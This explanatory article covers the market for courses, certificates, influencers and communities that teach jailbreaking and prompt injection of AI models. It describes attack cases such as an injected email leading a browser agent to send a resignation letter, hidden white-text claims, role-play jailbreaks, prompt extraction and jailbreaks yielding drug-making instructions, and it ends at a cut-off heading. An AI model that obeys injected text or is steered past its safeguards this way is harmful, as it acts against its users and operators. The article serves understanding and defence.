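# Paid courses, tutorials and influencers that teach the public to jailbreak and inject AI models

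## What jailbreaking and prompt injection are, and why lessons in them sell

Jailbreaking and prompt injection are two ways of making an artificial intelligence model give an answer or take an action that its makers, operators or users did not want. Both are unusually easy to teach because they work mainly through ordinary language and do not require breaking into a computer. Since about 2023, a small trade has grown up around teaching them through courses, certificates, newsletters, social media accounts and prize contests, most of them open to anyone.

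### Two attacks with different victims

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards exist to prevent. Safeguards are the training, filters, access rules and monitoring meant to keep a model from harmful uses. The attacker is the user, and the target is the model's own rules. The stakes can be very low. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes how Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used a jailbreak after ChatGPT declined to predict the winner of the US men's college basketball tournament. The jailbroken model picked Gonzaga, which did not win.

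In a prompt injection, text from an untrusted source makes an AI application follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which a website's database runs commands that somebody typed into a form. Willison (2025), in his running blog series *Prompt injection*, counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somewhere else. An attack that doesn't involve this is usually a jailbreak.

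The same series describes a harmless case that happened by accident in 2024. A developer built a demonstration chatbot that searched the manual for one of Willison's own programs and pasted the closest passages into its prompt. When somebody asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot answered as a witty gerbil. The manual included a sample command telling a model to play one, the search had returned that passage as the closest match, and the model followed the command. If someone hid a command to forward the user's email in a web page or a message, that would be an *indirect* prompt injection, one that sits in content the AI reads while doing a task. The user would have done nothing wrong and might never notice.

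The categories overlap. Somebody who types a sentence into a translation app and gets it to talk like a pirate has injected an instruction into the developer's prompt, even though that person is a user and not a third party. Teachers have also confused the terms. Learn Prompting, which sells courses in the subject, published an article in which its founder, Sander Schulhoff, says he misunderstood the difference until Willison and others debated it on social media. The confusion has practical consequences. Willison warns that a detector trained on known jailbreaks may miss an injected order to forward someone's sales figures, because nothing in that order looks forbidden.

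People in the field call an attack AI red teaming when the system's owner has agreed to it and the aim is to find weaknesses before others do. The techniques are the same as in an attack without permission.

People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". (A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden tasks.) Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the report on the finding and denied that it showed a bypass, in remarks that Willison (2026) collected.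 Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security problems but had then agreed to fix it, which is ordinary defensive work. The word "jailbreak" is therefore used for getting past a refusal even when the model produces nothing dangerous.

### Why neither flaw goes away

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any web page an agent has opened as one stream of tokens, the word fragments on which it computes, and it computes a likely continuation. Programmers eventually solved SQL injection with the parameterised query, which makes the database treat a form entry as data whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that language models offer no basis for an equivalent fix because they don't inherently distinguish data from instructions.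 The post warns that prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

Developers label the text a model processes with tags that mark which words come from the user, a web page or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether those labels hold up inside the model. They trained small classifiers, known as probes, on a model's internal activations, using identical web text wrapped in different labels so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled an entire short conversation about gardening as the user's words. The probes still classified passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, and gave only a 2% probability that they were user text. The degree of role confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to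 make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion and 70% of the time where they measured the most.

There is a proof as well, though a conditional one. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal representation of some text, whether that text came from a trusted source. If both kinds of text are equally common, the lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

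½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector would still be wrong one time in twenty. For single words the overlap is certain, because instructions and data both use words like "the" and "you" and the model starts by encoding each of them the same way everywhere. Deeper in the model, where a word's representation depends on its context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it. That step is only as good as the evidence for it, and the gardening experiment is evidence of roughly the right kind.

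The theorem rules out a guarantee, but some defences may still work better than others, and it does not cover designs in which something outside the model decides which tools an application may use. David C advises assuming that an attacker can confuse the model and limiting what a confused model can do.

Jailbreaks persist for a related reason. Developers train a model to decline dangerous requests, but the model learns a tendency to decline requests that resemble the training examples, and no line of code forbids the answer. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts in the study's collection worked less than a tenth of the time. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts then raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

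Companies therefore surround the model with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) notes that these filters reason less deeply than the model they guard, so they can miss a disguised request that the model still understands. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The same post calls full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible".

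Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because a determined attacker will keep trying until one gets through. That seems right for an agent with access to somebody's email, where one success may be enough. Defences against jailbreaks can meet a lower standard, because making jailbreaks narrow, slow and expensive still protects people. Published defences of both kinds have often worked less well than first reported. Willison summarises a 2025 test in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, let attackers adapt to 12 defences against jailbreaks and injections. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost every attack. In the new test, most failed more than 90% of the time, and human attackers got through all of them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports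 that training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain many versions of the same one.

### From role-play to agents

The best-known early jailbreaks were the "Do Anything Now" prompts of 2022 and 2023, which told ChatGPT to play a character without the usual rules. Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They found 803 accounts that had posted at least one. Of these, 632 posted only once, while 28 refined their prompts for more than 100 days. A few devoted authors supplied prompts to a much larger audience. One Reddit forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks drew 12,800 members in its first six months.

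Some of this already looked like teaching. Metz profiled Alex Albert, a 22-year-old student who ran a newsletter with several thousand followers and a website where visitors voted jailbreaks up or down. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted one of Albert's posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models".

Prompt injection developed alongside jailbreaking. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) traces it to work by Perez and Ribeiro, who showed that plain instructions could override a model's existing ones, and to later research that planted the instructions in outside content. Riedl tried something similar in 2023, but planted a false claim rather than an instruction. The claim was added to a personal web page in white text on a white background, and within a day or two Bing's chatbot was repeating it.

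Prompt injection became more serious when companies built agents that read pages and messages and then act for their users, because anyone who writes a page the agent reads may be able to steer what it does. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration on the company's own browser agent. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, and while working on it the agent read an email planted in the inbox and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI has since trained the agent against that class of attack, but considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that in July 2026 four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all through the same flaw.

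Attacking AI models has become harder. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) interviewed Matt Fredrikson, the head of Gray Swan, which stress-tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Fredrikson said that in 2024 clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-guarded models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. Prompts copied from a 2023 forum mostly no longer work, and this helps people who sell lessons because the material keeps going out of date.

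### Who buys

The most respectable demand comes from companies that need testers. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to attack leading models as the work has grown more technical, and Gray Swan now offers beginners' exercises, certificates and a route into testing work for clients alongside its prize contests. The top performer on its original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson also thinks that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, which may be true, though Gray Swan has an interest in people believing it. Developers also need lessons, to avoid building something that a stranger's email can hijack. David C notes that many courses on building AI systems cover prompt injection, but not all.

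It is less clear how long companies will need so many human testers. The resignation letter came from an automated attacker, an AI model OpenAI trained to look for injections, and it found strategies that the company's human red team had not.

Hobbyists mostly want fewer refusals, or the pleasure of beating one. Albert compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game, and used jailbreaks for tasks such as imitating Ernest Hemingway, which ChatGPT would do anyway but which Albert thought it did better without its restrictions. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that this was mostly playful hacking, in a tradition that goes back to people who tricked telephone networks in the 1950s. AI companies add to the demand when they block legitimate work, because people who are repeatedly refused have a reason to learn a way around it. Anthropic deliberately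 set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and acknowledged that many users had complained.

Some people want to learn these techniques to do harm. Shen and colleagues noted in 2023 that jailbreak prompts were appearing in underground services, and Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for use against AI agents. This shows that the demand exists, but not that such people buy public courses. Criminals who can build their own tools may have little use for a beginner's course, but less skilled ones might buy one. Sellers who take card payments usually cannot tell which customers mean harm.

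A well-meaning student can also do different things with knowledge of each attack. A developer who learns how injection works can cut an application's permissions. Someone who learns to jailbreak a commercial model cannot repair it and can only report the technique to its maker, as Anthropic now invites researchers to do. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a jailbreak as worse the more easily an attacker can obtain it, and a popular lesson makes that very easy. Lessons in the two attacks may well have different effects, and the case for or against selling them depends on how much they spread the ability to misuse AI and how much they build defence.

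## The courses and certificates on sale: sellers, prices and buyers

Anyone can learn the basics of attacking AI models for free, but paid lessons can cost more than $2,000. Most of the sellers already taught people to attack websites and company networks before adding AI.

Schulhoff, the founder of Learn Prompting, published a free guide to writing prompts in 2022 and later organised HackAPrompt, a contest in attacking AI models. The company's main course is now the *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass + AIRTP+ Certification*, which costs $1,199 and takes about 25 hours. Students watch 14 recorded videos, attack models on the HackAPrompt platform and then sit a 24-hour, open-note exam with 40 questions and two live challenges. They can also skip the lessons and buy one attempt at the exam for $299, sold as the *AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)*.

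The established security trainers mostly want students with more experience. OffSec's *AI-300* costs $1,749, and OffSec recommends that students first earn its OSCP, a well-known hacking certificate, or have equivalent experience. Nethercott and Douglas's *SEC536*, a three-day class for the training company SANS, includes 15 practical exercises. The exam costs extra. At a conference in spring 2026, SANS (2026) offered attempts at $999 to people who had booked a course. Hack The Box, a subscription site for practising hacking, launched an AI certificate in April (*Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE*, 2026). The certificate comes with an annual plan, and Hack The Box raised the plan's price from $490 to $550 in October (*Pricing changes on HTB Academy*). CyberWarFare Labs' *AI Red Team Analyst* is much cheaper, with a list price of $49 and a selling price of $29.

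Independent teachers sell courses through marketplaces. Sidana's *Full MasterClass AI, RAG, Jaibreak Red Teaming 2026* offers a little over three hours of video on Udemy. In Coursera's *Security for AI Applications*, beginners attack a practice chatbot and then repair it. Two members of Microsoft's AI red team lead Informa Connect's *Offensive Security for GenAI Models and Agent Systems*, a $799 recorded course sold under the name of the hacking conference Black Hat. *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the newest course, which lasts eight hours and was made by the security consultancy SpecterOps in partnership with OpenAI.

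Some of the free material is substantial. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming 101* has ten episodes with practice labs. In PortSwigger's *Lab* on indirect prompt injection, students try to make a mock online shop's chatbot delete another customer's account.

Prices are in US dollars, as the sellers listed them in the second half of 2026 unless the text above gives another date.

| Seller and course | Price | Length | Intended students | Entry requirements | Certificate |
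|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn Prompting, masterclass | $1,199; exam alone $299 | About 25 hours | Security staff, AI developers, managers, career changers | Familiarity with tools like ChatGPT "useful" | AIRTP+, by 24-hour exam |
| OffSec, AI-300 | $1,749 once or $2,749 a year | 65 hours | Experienced security professionals, AI engineers | Hacking, networking and scripting experience; OSCP recommended | OSAI+, by 24-hour supervised exam |
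| Nethercott and Douglas, SEC536 for SANS | Course fee, plus $999 for the exam | 3 days live or 18 hours recorded | Security testers, engineers, data scientists, managers | Basic knowledge of web applications and their security | GAIPT, by exam |
| Hack The Box, AI Red Teamer path | $550 a year | 12 modules | Security professionals, AI researchers | Annual subscription | COAE, by 7-day exam |
| Informa Connect, Black Hat course led by Microsoft staff | $799 | Self-paced, 6 months' access | Security professionals, AI engineers, managers | Intermediate Python, basic machine learning | Digital badge |
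| SpecterOps with OpenAI, as described by Lagonsin | None given at launch by Lagonsin | 8 hours, 30 days' access | Security practitioners | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| CyberWarFare Labs, AI-RTA | $29 (listed at $49) | About 30 days | Security staff, AI developers, students | Basic security, Python and web skills | AI-RTA |
| Sidana, on Udemy | Varies with promotions | 3 hours 20 minutes of video | Security testers, AI developers | Basic Python and command line | No exam listed |
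| Coursera, Security for AI Applications | In a subscription, $239 a year on offer | About 10 hours | Anyone who builds or runs software | None | Certificate for online profiles |
| Microsoft, AI Red Teaming 101 | Free | 10 episodes | Security staff, engineers, business leaders | None stated | None mentioned |
| PortSwigger, AI labs | Free | Separate exercises | People learning web security | Some knowledge of how applications call AI models | None mentioned |

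The $799 Black Hat course overlaps a good deal with Microsoft's free series. Both teach the same two attacks that work over several turns of conversation, and both teach PyRIT, Microsoft's free testing tool. Buyers are therefore paying mostly for exercises, structure and a badge.

### How the sellers make money

The simplest business is selling a course for a one-time fee, which Learn Prompting used to do with live classes. In 2025, Schulhoff's *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass* cost $1,495 and was capped at 150 people per class, so a full class would have brought in about $224,000 before discounts and costs. Conference classes cost more. DEF CON's *AI SecureOps* charged $2,000 for two days in Las Vegas in August 2026. Recorded courses are cheaper, and the seller can keep selling them without hiring a room or a teacher. Learn Prompting cut the price of its recorded version to $839.30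 for a Black Friday sale that ended on December 1.

Hack The Box and Coursera depend on subscriptions. Hack The Box bundles its exam vouchers with annual plans, which pushes anyone who wants a certificate towards paying for a year. The lessons alone cost much less. Unlocking the *AI Red Teamer* path takes 970 credits, and 1,000 credits cost $200. The $10-a-month student plan also covers the same tiers of lessons as the $550 plan, so a student can apparently complete the whole path for a few months' fees. AI security is a tiny part of Coursera's business. Its *Secure AI*, a four-hour course in red teaming and safety filters, is one of more than 10,000 programmes in the same subscription.

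Some certificates expire, so sellers can earn money from the same candidate more than once. Learn Prompting's certificate expires after two years. OffSec gives successful candidates a permanent certificate and a "plus" version that expires after three years unless the holder passes another exam or completes further training.

Most sellers would like an employer to pay. Learn Prompting quotes prices for teams and says that most of its students' companies pay for the course. Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)* directs teams to the company's corporate plans, and Informa Connect's *Black Hat On-Demand* offers passes for groups of three to ten or more. Many security staff also have to log hours of continuing education to keep their qualifications, which adds to the demand. OffSec's course can count for up to 40 of those hours, the SANS course for 18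 and Learn Prompting's for 11.

Consultancies can afford to teach cheaply because their courses also advertise their other services to likely clients, such as managers who come away worried about their company's chatbot. In March 2026, Antisyphon Training's *Workshop* on hacking AI applications offered four hours of live teaching and a certificate of completion for $25. SpecterOps (2026) opened an online academy in July with free registration and promised to keep the lessons aligned with its services, research and products. Its services include AI red teaming and AI security assessments.

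PortSwigger has something similar to gain, since it sells software for testing websites and its free labs train the people who use such software. Some of its newer exercises also record students' conversations with the AI, which could be useful to a company that builds testing tools.

### Claimed learners and named clients

Schulhoff says his courses have trained three million people, the largest number in this market, but that figure covers all his teaching on generative AI. The red teaming class was far smaller. The six live classes numbered on the 2025 sales page took 900 people in total if they all had the same cap and filled up. The same page described the course as popular and listed five enrollments in the previous week.

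Figures counted by the platforms themselves are more trustworthy, and they are also small. Sidana's Udemy course had 308 students and 18 ratings. On the practice site behind PentesterLab's *AI Security*, 161 students had completed an introductory exercise in which the model has no safeguards and the student simply asks it for a secret. Hack The Box says that "thousands" have worked on its AI path. That is plausible for a large site, but the figure comes from the seller. GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security* advertises a game that more than 10,000 developers have used. GitHub gave that figure when it launched the game's first season about AI, so those developers had presumably played earlier seasons on other subjects. Judging from these few numbers, a typical paid course probably has hundreds of students, or a few thousand at most.

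Learn Prompting said that one class of 150 included professionals from Microsoft, Google, Capital One, IBM, ServiceNow and Walmart, but this doesn't show that those companies chose the course or even knew about it. In a testimonial, a Microsoft employee thanks Schulhoff for an internal workshop with 1,696 attendees, which is better evidence of a company's interest but concerns a different event. In another, OpenAI's former head of developer relations says only that the people at Learn Prompting "do a great job!" The company now says that most of its reviews describe the old live classes, not the recordings on sale today.

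The research behind the course is easier to check. Schulhoff's paper on the HackAPrompt contest won a prize at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, and he and a colleague worked on the 2025 test of published defences that Willison summarised. This is good evidence that the teacher knows the subject, though it doesn't show how much students learn.

Descriptions of a course's size can also mislead. Sidana promises 11 modules and 28 practical labs, but Udemy lists 6 sections and 16 lectures. The first module of Coursera's beginner course is listed at five hours, but its 14 videos total 19 minutes. Most of the remaining time is for nine readings, which are allotted 30 minutes each, and four of them are lists of key terms. CyberWarFare Labs sold its certificate course while telling buyers that it would announce the exam and certification later.

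Rankings of courses are often advertisements. Learn Prompting's *Top 8 Online AI Red Teaming Courses [Free & Paid]* puts three of the company's own courses in the top three places. It rates the masterclass as "advanced", though the sales page requires little more than familiarity with ChatGPT. The list also includes cheaper rivals, such as an eight-hour NVIDIA course for $90. Securium Academy's *OffSec OSAI+ vs EC-Council COASP* calls those two certificates the most credible in the world and says they are available exclusively through Securium, but OffSec and the certification body EC-Council both sell them on their own websites.

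### Whether employers want the certificates

Sellers make strong claims about jobs. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming*, a page for its lower-level exam, cites unnamed "industry data" for a median total pay of nearly $178,000. Even if the figure is right, it describes people who already have such jobs, many of whom probably had years of security experience first, and it doesn't measure how much a certificate adds. Learn Prompting told buyers on the page for its higher-level exam that the badge would show recruiters they were in the "top 1%" of AI red teaming experts. No exam can establish that without some count of the experts and a way to rank them. The company's newer exam page makes the more modest claim that the certificate shows its holder passed the Learn Prompting assessment.

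Job advertisements that ask for these certificates by name would be better evidence. OffSec, SANS, Hack The Box and CyberWarFare Labs all describe jobs that their courses suit, but their course pages don't cite any advertisement that requires or prefers the certificate. They may not have had time to collect any. Hack The Box launched its certificate in April 2026, OffSec's dates from the end of March and CyberWarFare Labs released its course in August. For now, buyers have no good reason to think that employers will require these certificates.

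The US Defense Department's 8140 framework sets out which qualifications people need for particular cybersecurity roles. GIAC, which issues SANS certificates, says it designed its new AI certificates to support that framework, but this doesn't mean the department has approved them. If it did, the certificates could become a formal requirement, which would give them a value that doesn't depend on recruiters' opinions.

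The sellers also argue that employers are short of people with these skills. Hack The Box reported that only 43% of those who registered for a ten-day AI red teaming contest completed even one challenge, and called this a clear sign of a skills gap. But the figure doesn't separate people who tried and failed from those who never started, who are common in online contests. Hack The Box also used the figure to introduce training it was about to sell. The shortage may well be real, since Gray Swan also complains of one. Still, Gray Swan's success with a lawyer suggests that results can matter more than a formal background.

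Some certificates should give an employer better evidence of skill than others. OffSec's candidates spend 24 hours attacking a simulated company while an OffSec employee supervises. Hack The Box gives candidates seven days and requires them to write a professional report, which is much of what a security tester does at work. By contrast, Informa Connect awards its badge as soon as the student completes the module. A practical exam is probably worth most to security workers who want to move into AI. CyberWarFare Labs' $29 certificate may be a cheap way for a complete beginner to find out whether the work is interesting, but it's a weak qualification for the six job roles the company lists with it.

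### Who can enrol

Almost anyone can buy these courses. Learn Prompting gives access as soon as the payment goes through, and Informa Connect emails access automatically once the customer fills in a form. Neither describes any check on who customers are, where they work or why they want to learn. The course pages of OffSec, SANS, CyberWarFare Labs, Udemy and Coursera don't describe one either. Their entry requirements concern skill and are usually only advice. Paying by card records a name, which might deter a few people or help an investigator later, but it doesn't show why the buyer wants the course.

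EC-Council comes closest to a real check. Its *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* requires exam candidates to have either two years of work in information security or official training. The course starts at $1,699, so a person without the experience can buy the training instead. The rule also restricts who sits the exam, not who sees the lessons. OffSec's supervision has the same limit, because students have had the material for months by the time an examiner watches them. These checks protect the certificate's reputation but weren't built to keep knowledge from people who might misuse it.

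Admitting only security staff would exclude the career changers and students whom Learn Prompting and CyberWarFare Labs count among their intended customers. It would also achieve little while Microsoft shows much of the same material in free videos. Checking who enrols makes more sense where the seller provides something that free videos don't, such as personal coaching or access to a more capable model.

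### What it means that OpenAI helped to make a course

Schroeder (2026) announced the SpecterOps course, *Adversary Intelligence: LLM Tradecraft*, on September 30 in *Introducing Adversary Intelligence*. According to Lagonsin, SpecterOps researchers built it with OpenAI's latest models, and students get 30 days of access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of the course's three main parts includes prompt injection and jailbreaks. The other two deal with building and assessing AI systems, and with using AI for defensive security work.

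AI companies had been moving this way for some time. Google helped Hack The Box develop its AI path in 2025, and Microsoft's staff have been teaching at Black Hat. The step is still notable for OpenAI, which sees a great deal of misuse of its own models and evidently believes that it benefits enough from security staff who understand these attacks to outweigh any harm the lessons might do. That judgement deserves some weight, but it applies to a course for professionals with practice labs and doesn't support selling working jailbreaks for ChatGPT.

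OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the course, which is part of Daybreak, its programme for supplying AI models to people who defend computer systems. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, reports that the programme includes $1 billion of subsidised access for groups such as water utilities and local governments. Another consultancy, TrustedSec, joined in October and plans to use OpenAI's models in its work for clients. SpecterOps joined OpenAI's partner network in November and now brings the programme's tools for authorised attacks to corporate customers (SpecterOps, 2026). A student who spends a month with Codex may keep paying for it, and one who likes the course may hire SpecterOps, which will then use OpenAI's models.

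A teacher with those ties might go easy on OpenAI's products, though not necessarily. Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice*, a live class run by Microsoft, let students examine real flaws found in Microsoft's own products and services, which an outside teacher would struggle to offer. A buyer could fairly ask whether SpecterOps can be as frank about OpenAI.

OpenAI restricts access to its tools more than access to the lessons. TrustedSec can use the specialised security models only where OpenAI approves, while Lagonsin mentions no such approval for students of the SpecterOps course. This makes sense if OpenAI thinks a capable model helps an attacker far more than an explanation of how attacks work does.

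## How influencers, communities and contests earn money from attack techniques

Some people who teach attacks on AI models build an audience by giving away jailbreaks and only later make money from it, such as by selling a course or testing models for a company.

The process often begins on the day a company releases a new model. The first person to get round its safeguards in public has something nobody else can offer, at least for a few hours, and people need no expertise to understand or share a screenshot of a forbidden answer. Some of those who see it follow the account. The poster can then invite them to a newsletter or chat community and reach them without relying on a social network to show them each post. Members of a chat community also share their own discoveries, which gives the organiser a steady supply of free material. By then, course buyers, sponsors and companies that need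 testers may recognise the organiser's name. Most people never get that far, and most of the accounts that Shen and colleagues studied posted a jailbreak only once.

Contests are another way into this business. Valen Tagliabue, a guest instructor in Learn Prompting's masterclass, was on the team that won the first HackAPrompt contest. Joseph Thacker, another guest instructor, has submitted more than 1,000 flaws through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws under set rules.

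### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known jailbreaker posts anonymously as Pliny the Liberator, formerly Pliny the Prompter. VentureBeat (2024), which interviewed Pliny by direct message, reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024, and that Pliny posted a jailbreak for it on X at 2:29 that afternoon. Until OpenAI fixed the problem, anyone could paste the text into ChatGPT and get explicit song lyrics or an attempted diagnosis from an X-ray. Pliny's earlier jailbreaks had also led models to explain how to make methamphetamine.

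Pliny's community on the chat service Discord began in 2023 with a few friends from Twitter, who challenged each other to make custom chatbots reveal their hidden instructions. By December 2025 it had 40,000 members, according to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, an admiring podcast episode with Pliny and a collaborator, John V. Pliny also publishes a free collection of jailbreak prompts, Libertas. The podcast's hosts say that a decorative divider from Pliny's prompts is now so common in training data that models insert it into WhatsApp messages without being asked, which would mean the prompts' influence has spread well beyond the people who looked for them.

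Pliny also leads BT6, a group of 28 hackers who vet new members for skill and integrity. BT6's website credits Pliny with breaking every leading model within hours of its release. Pliny is certainly fast, but the record is hard to judge because the site doesn't define a break. It could mean getting a model to write one rude song or finding a universal jailbreak, which is much harder.

Asked about motives, Pliny told VentureBeat, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." To Pliny, finding a jailbreak felt like liberating the AI and like a personal victory over researchers with far more resources. Pliny also hoped to convince people that guardrails and filters are mostly futile, and argued that jailbroken models are more useful for jokes, songs and medical or financial analysis. Pliny also thinks removing the "chains" from AI models now could make a conflict between humans and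 sentient AI less likely.

In the same interview, Pliny called publishing jailbreaks a public service that helps AI companies do their job. This is hard to reconcile with Pliny's view that filters are futile, since someone who believes that has little reason to help a company improve them. Pliny and John V told Latent Space that real security comes from protecting the whole system around a model, and that real safety work happens in the physical world. On that view, a public jailbreak is still useful because it stops people from relying on the model's refusals. David C gives similar advice about prompt injection. This argument is weaker for a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon, because the explanation itself is the harm and the company may have no later chance to intervene.

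Much less is on record about Pliny's income. In 2024 Pliny was living on contract work that included some red teaming. In June 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave Pliny one of its grants for open-source AI. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) says the money was not an investment and doesn't give the amount. Pliny told VentureBeat that AI companies had been in touch and were "quite impressed".

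According to Latent Space, Pliny and John V refused work for large companies, and Pliny sat out a $30,000 bounty from Anthropic after a dispute over software bugs, faulty judging and whether the data would be public. BT6 won't take on work if it can't publish the data. These refusals suggest that Pliny isn't simply trying to earn as much as possible. They also protect a reputation for independence, which presumably helped win the grant.

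### David McCarthy and r/ChatGPTJailbreak

David McCarthy ran a much larger community, the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak, for nearly two years. It had more than 229,000 users when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025). Its members looked for ways around AI safety filters, some to understand the limits of the models and others to produce content that the companies prohibited. Many of them moved to Discord after the ban.

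A community of that size is valuable even if hardly anyone in it will pay. If one member in a thousand had bought a course, there would have been 229 students, more than enough to fill one of Learn Prompting's old live classes. McCarthy had to start again without the forum, and used a free 45-minute online lesson that July to promote an "upcoming full course" (McCarthy, 2026, *AI Jailbreaking for Everyone*). The course is on Maven, a marketplace for live online classes, and McCarthy's main credentials for teaching it are the forum and having taught at Learn Prompting.

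In *AI Jailbreaking for Beginners*, McCarthy defends the course by arguing that AI is going into more everyday products, which creates more weaknesses to exploit, and that companies want people who can find them before criminals do. McCarthy says writing jailbreaks is a core skill for that work, but no professional course is devoted entirely to it, although there are countless courses on AI red teaming in general. McCarthy also says the skill isn't inherently bad and can be used ethically. Students practise on a model McCarthy set up for the purpose, so they don't need to attack a commercial one.

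McCarthy also argues that AI companies train their models on jailbreak prompts, which made the forum "free research" for them. The claim has some support. Members were unpaid, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Metz in 2023 that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from the results, though it might suspend or ban someone who kept breaking its rules. But when somebody posted a jailbreak on the forum, 229,000 other people could read it at the same time as OpenAI. A private report would have given the company the same information without spreading the jailbreak.

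The claim to fill a gap is weaker, because McCarthy acknowledges elsewhere that other courses typically teach jailbreaking as part of a wider programme in AI security. A professional tester would probably be better off with one of those. Practice in writing jailbreaks teaches testers how to make a chatbot break its rules, but they also have to judge how serious the problem is and explain to the owner how to limit the damage.

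It's also unclear who the course is for. McCarthy separates red teamers, who attack AI to fix it, from jailbreakers, who attack it "for reasons too numerous to count", and admits that some people just want to subvert safety for its own sake. The case for the course depends almost entirely on red teamers, but McCarthy welcomes people who have never used a language model. McCarthy's own appeal comes from jailbreaking. On the Maven profile, McCarthy adapts a Batman villain's line to say that most red teamers "adopted the darkness" while McCarthy was born in it. The joke is also good marketing, because very few of the hundreds of people who can teach AI security ran the internet's biggest jailbreaking forum.

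### Jailbreaks as headlines

Many more people come across jailbreaks through general newsletters and podcasts about AI, where an attack is just one way to get attention. The social media account Chatgptricks, for example, runs a free newsletter called Sentient. Its 2025 issue *How To Jailbreak ChatGPT* put a jailbreak in the headline next to a promise of making money with AI agents. The rest of the issue covered a tool that makes viral videos, a way to sort email and an agent that applies for jobs.

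The jailbreak was a role-play trick that the editors said was two years old. Their examples of refusals it might overcome were ChatGPT declining to help somebody avoid paying too much tax and declining to name the worst person in the world. They asked readers to "please do it safely!" and joked that nobody should say where they had learned it.

This business depends more on readers than on good jailbreaks, so an account like this can drop jailbreaks as soon as another subject attracts more people. The editors offered free prompts to readers who shared the newsletter, and further rewards to those who referred more people. They recommended an expensive video tool, but said nobody had paid them to do so. They also reprinted the account's most popular recent post, which was about where three technology billionaires sat at Donald Trump's inauguration and had more than 500,000 views and 17,600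 likes.

Sponsorship is easier to see in podcasts. The Cognitive Revolution's *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, an interview with Alex Albert, carried an ad for Omneky, which generates ads with AI. Listeners who mentioned the show got 10% off. Omneky paid to reach people interested in AI and had no stake in whether they learned to jailbreak models.

A creator in this position has little reason to test a technique carefully or report it to the model's maker, because the headline only has to get somebody to open the email. An old trick for getting tax advice probably does very little harm. The audience is more worrying, because it includes many people who would never have searched for a jailbreak. A general newsletter that picked up a new and powerful technique could spread it faster than a specialist forum would.

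### Gray Swan's Arena

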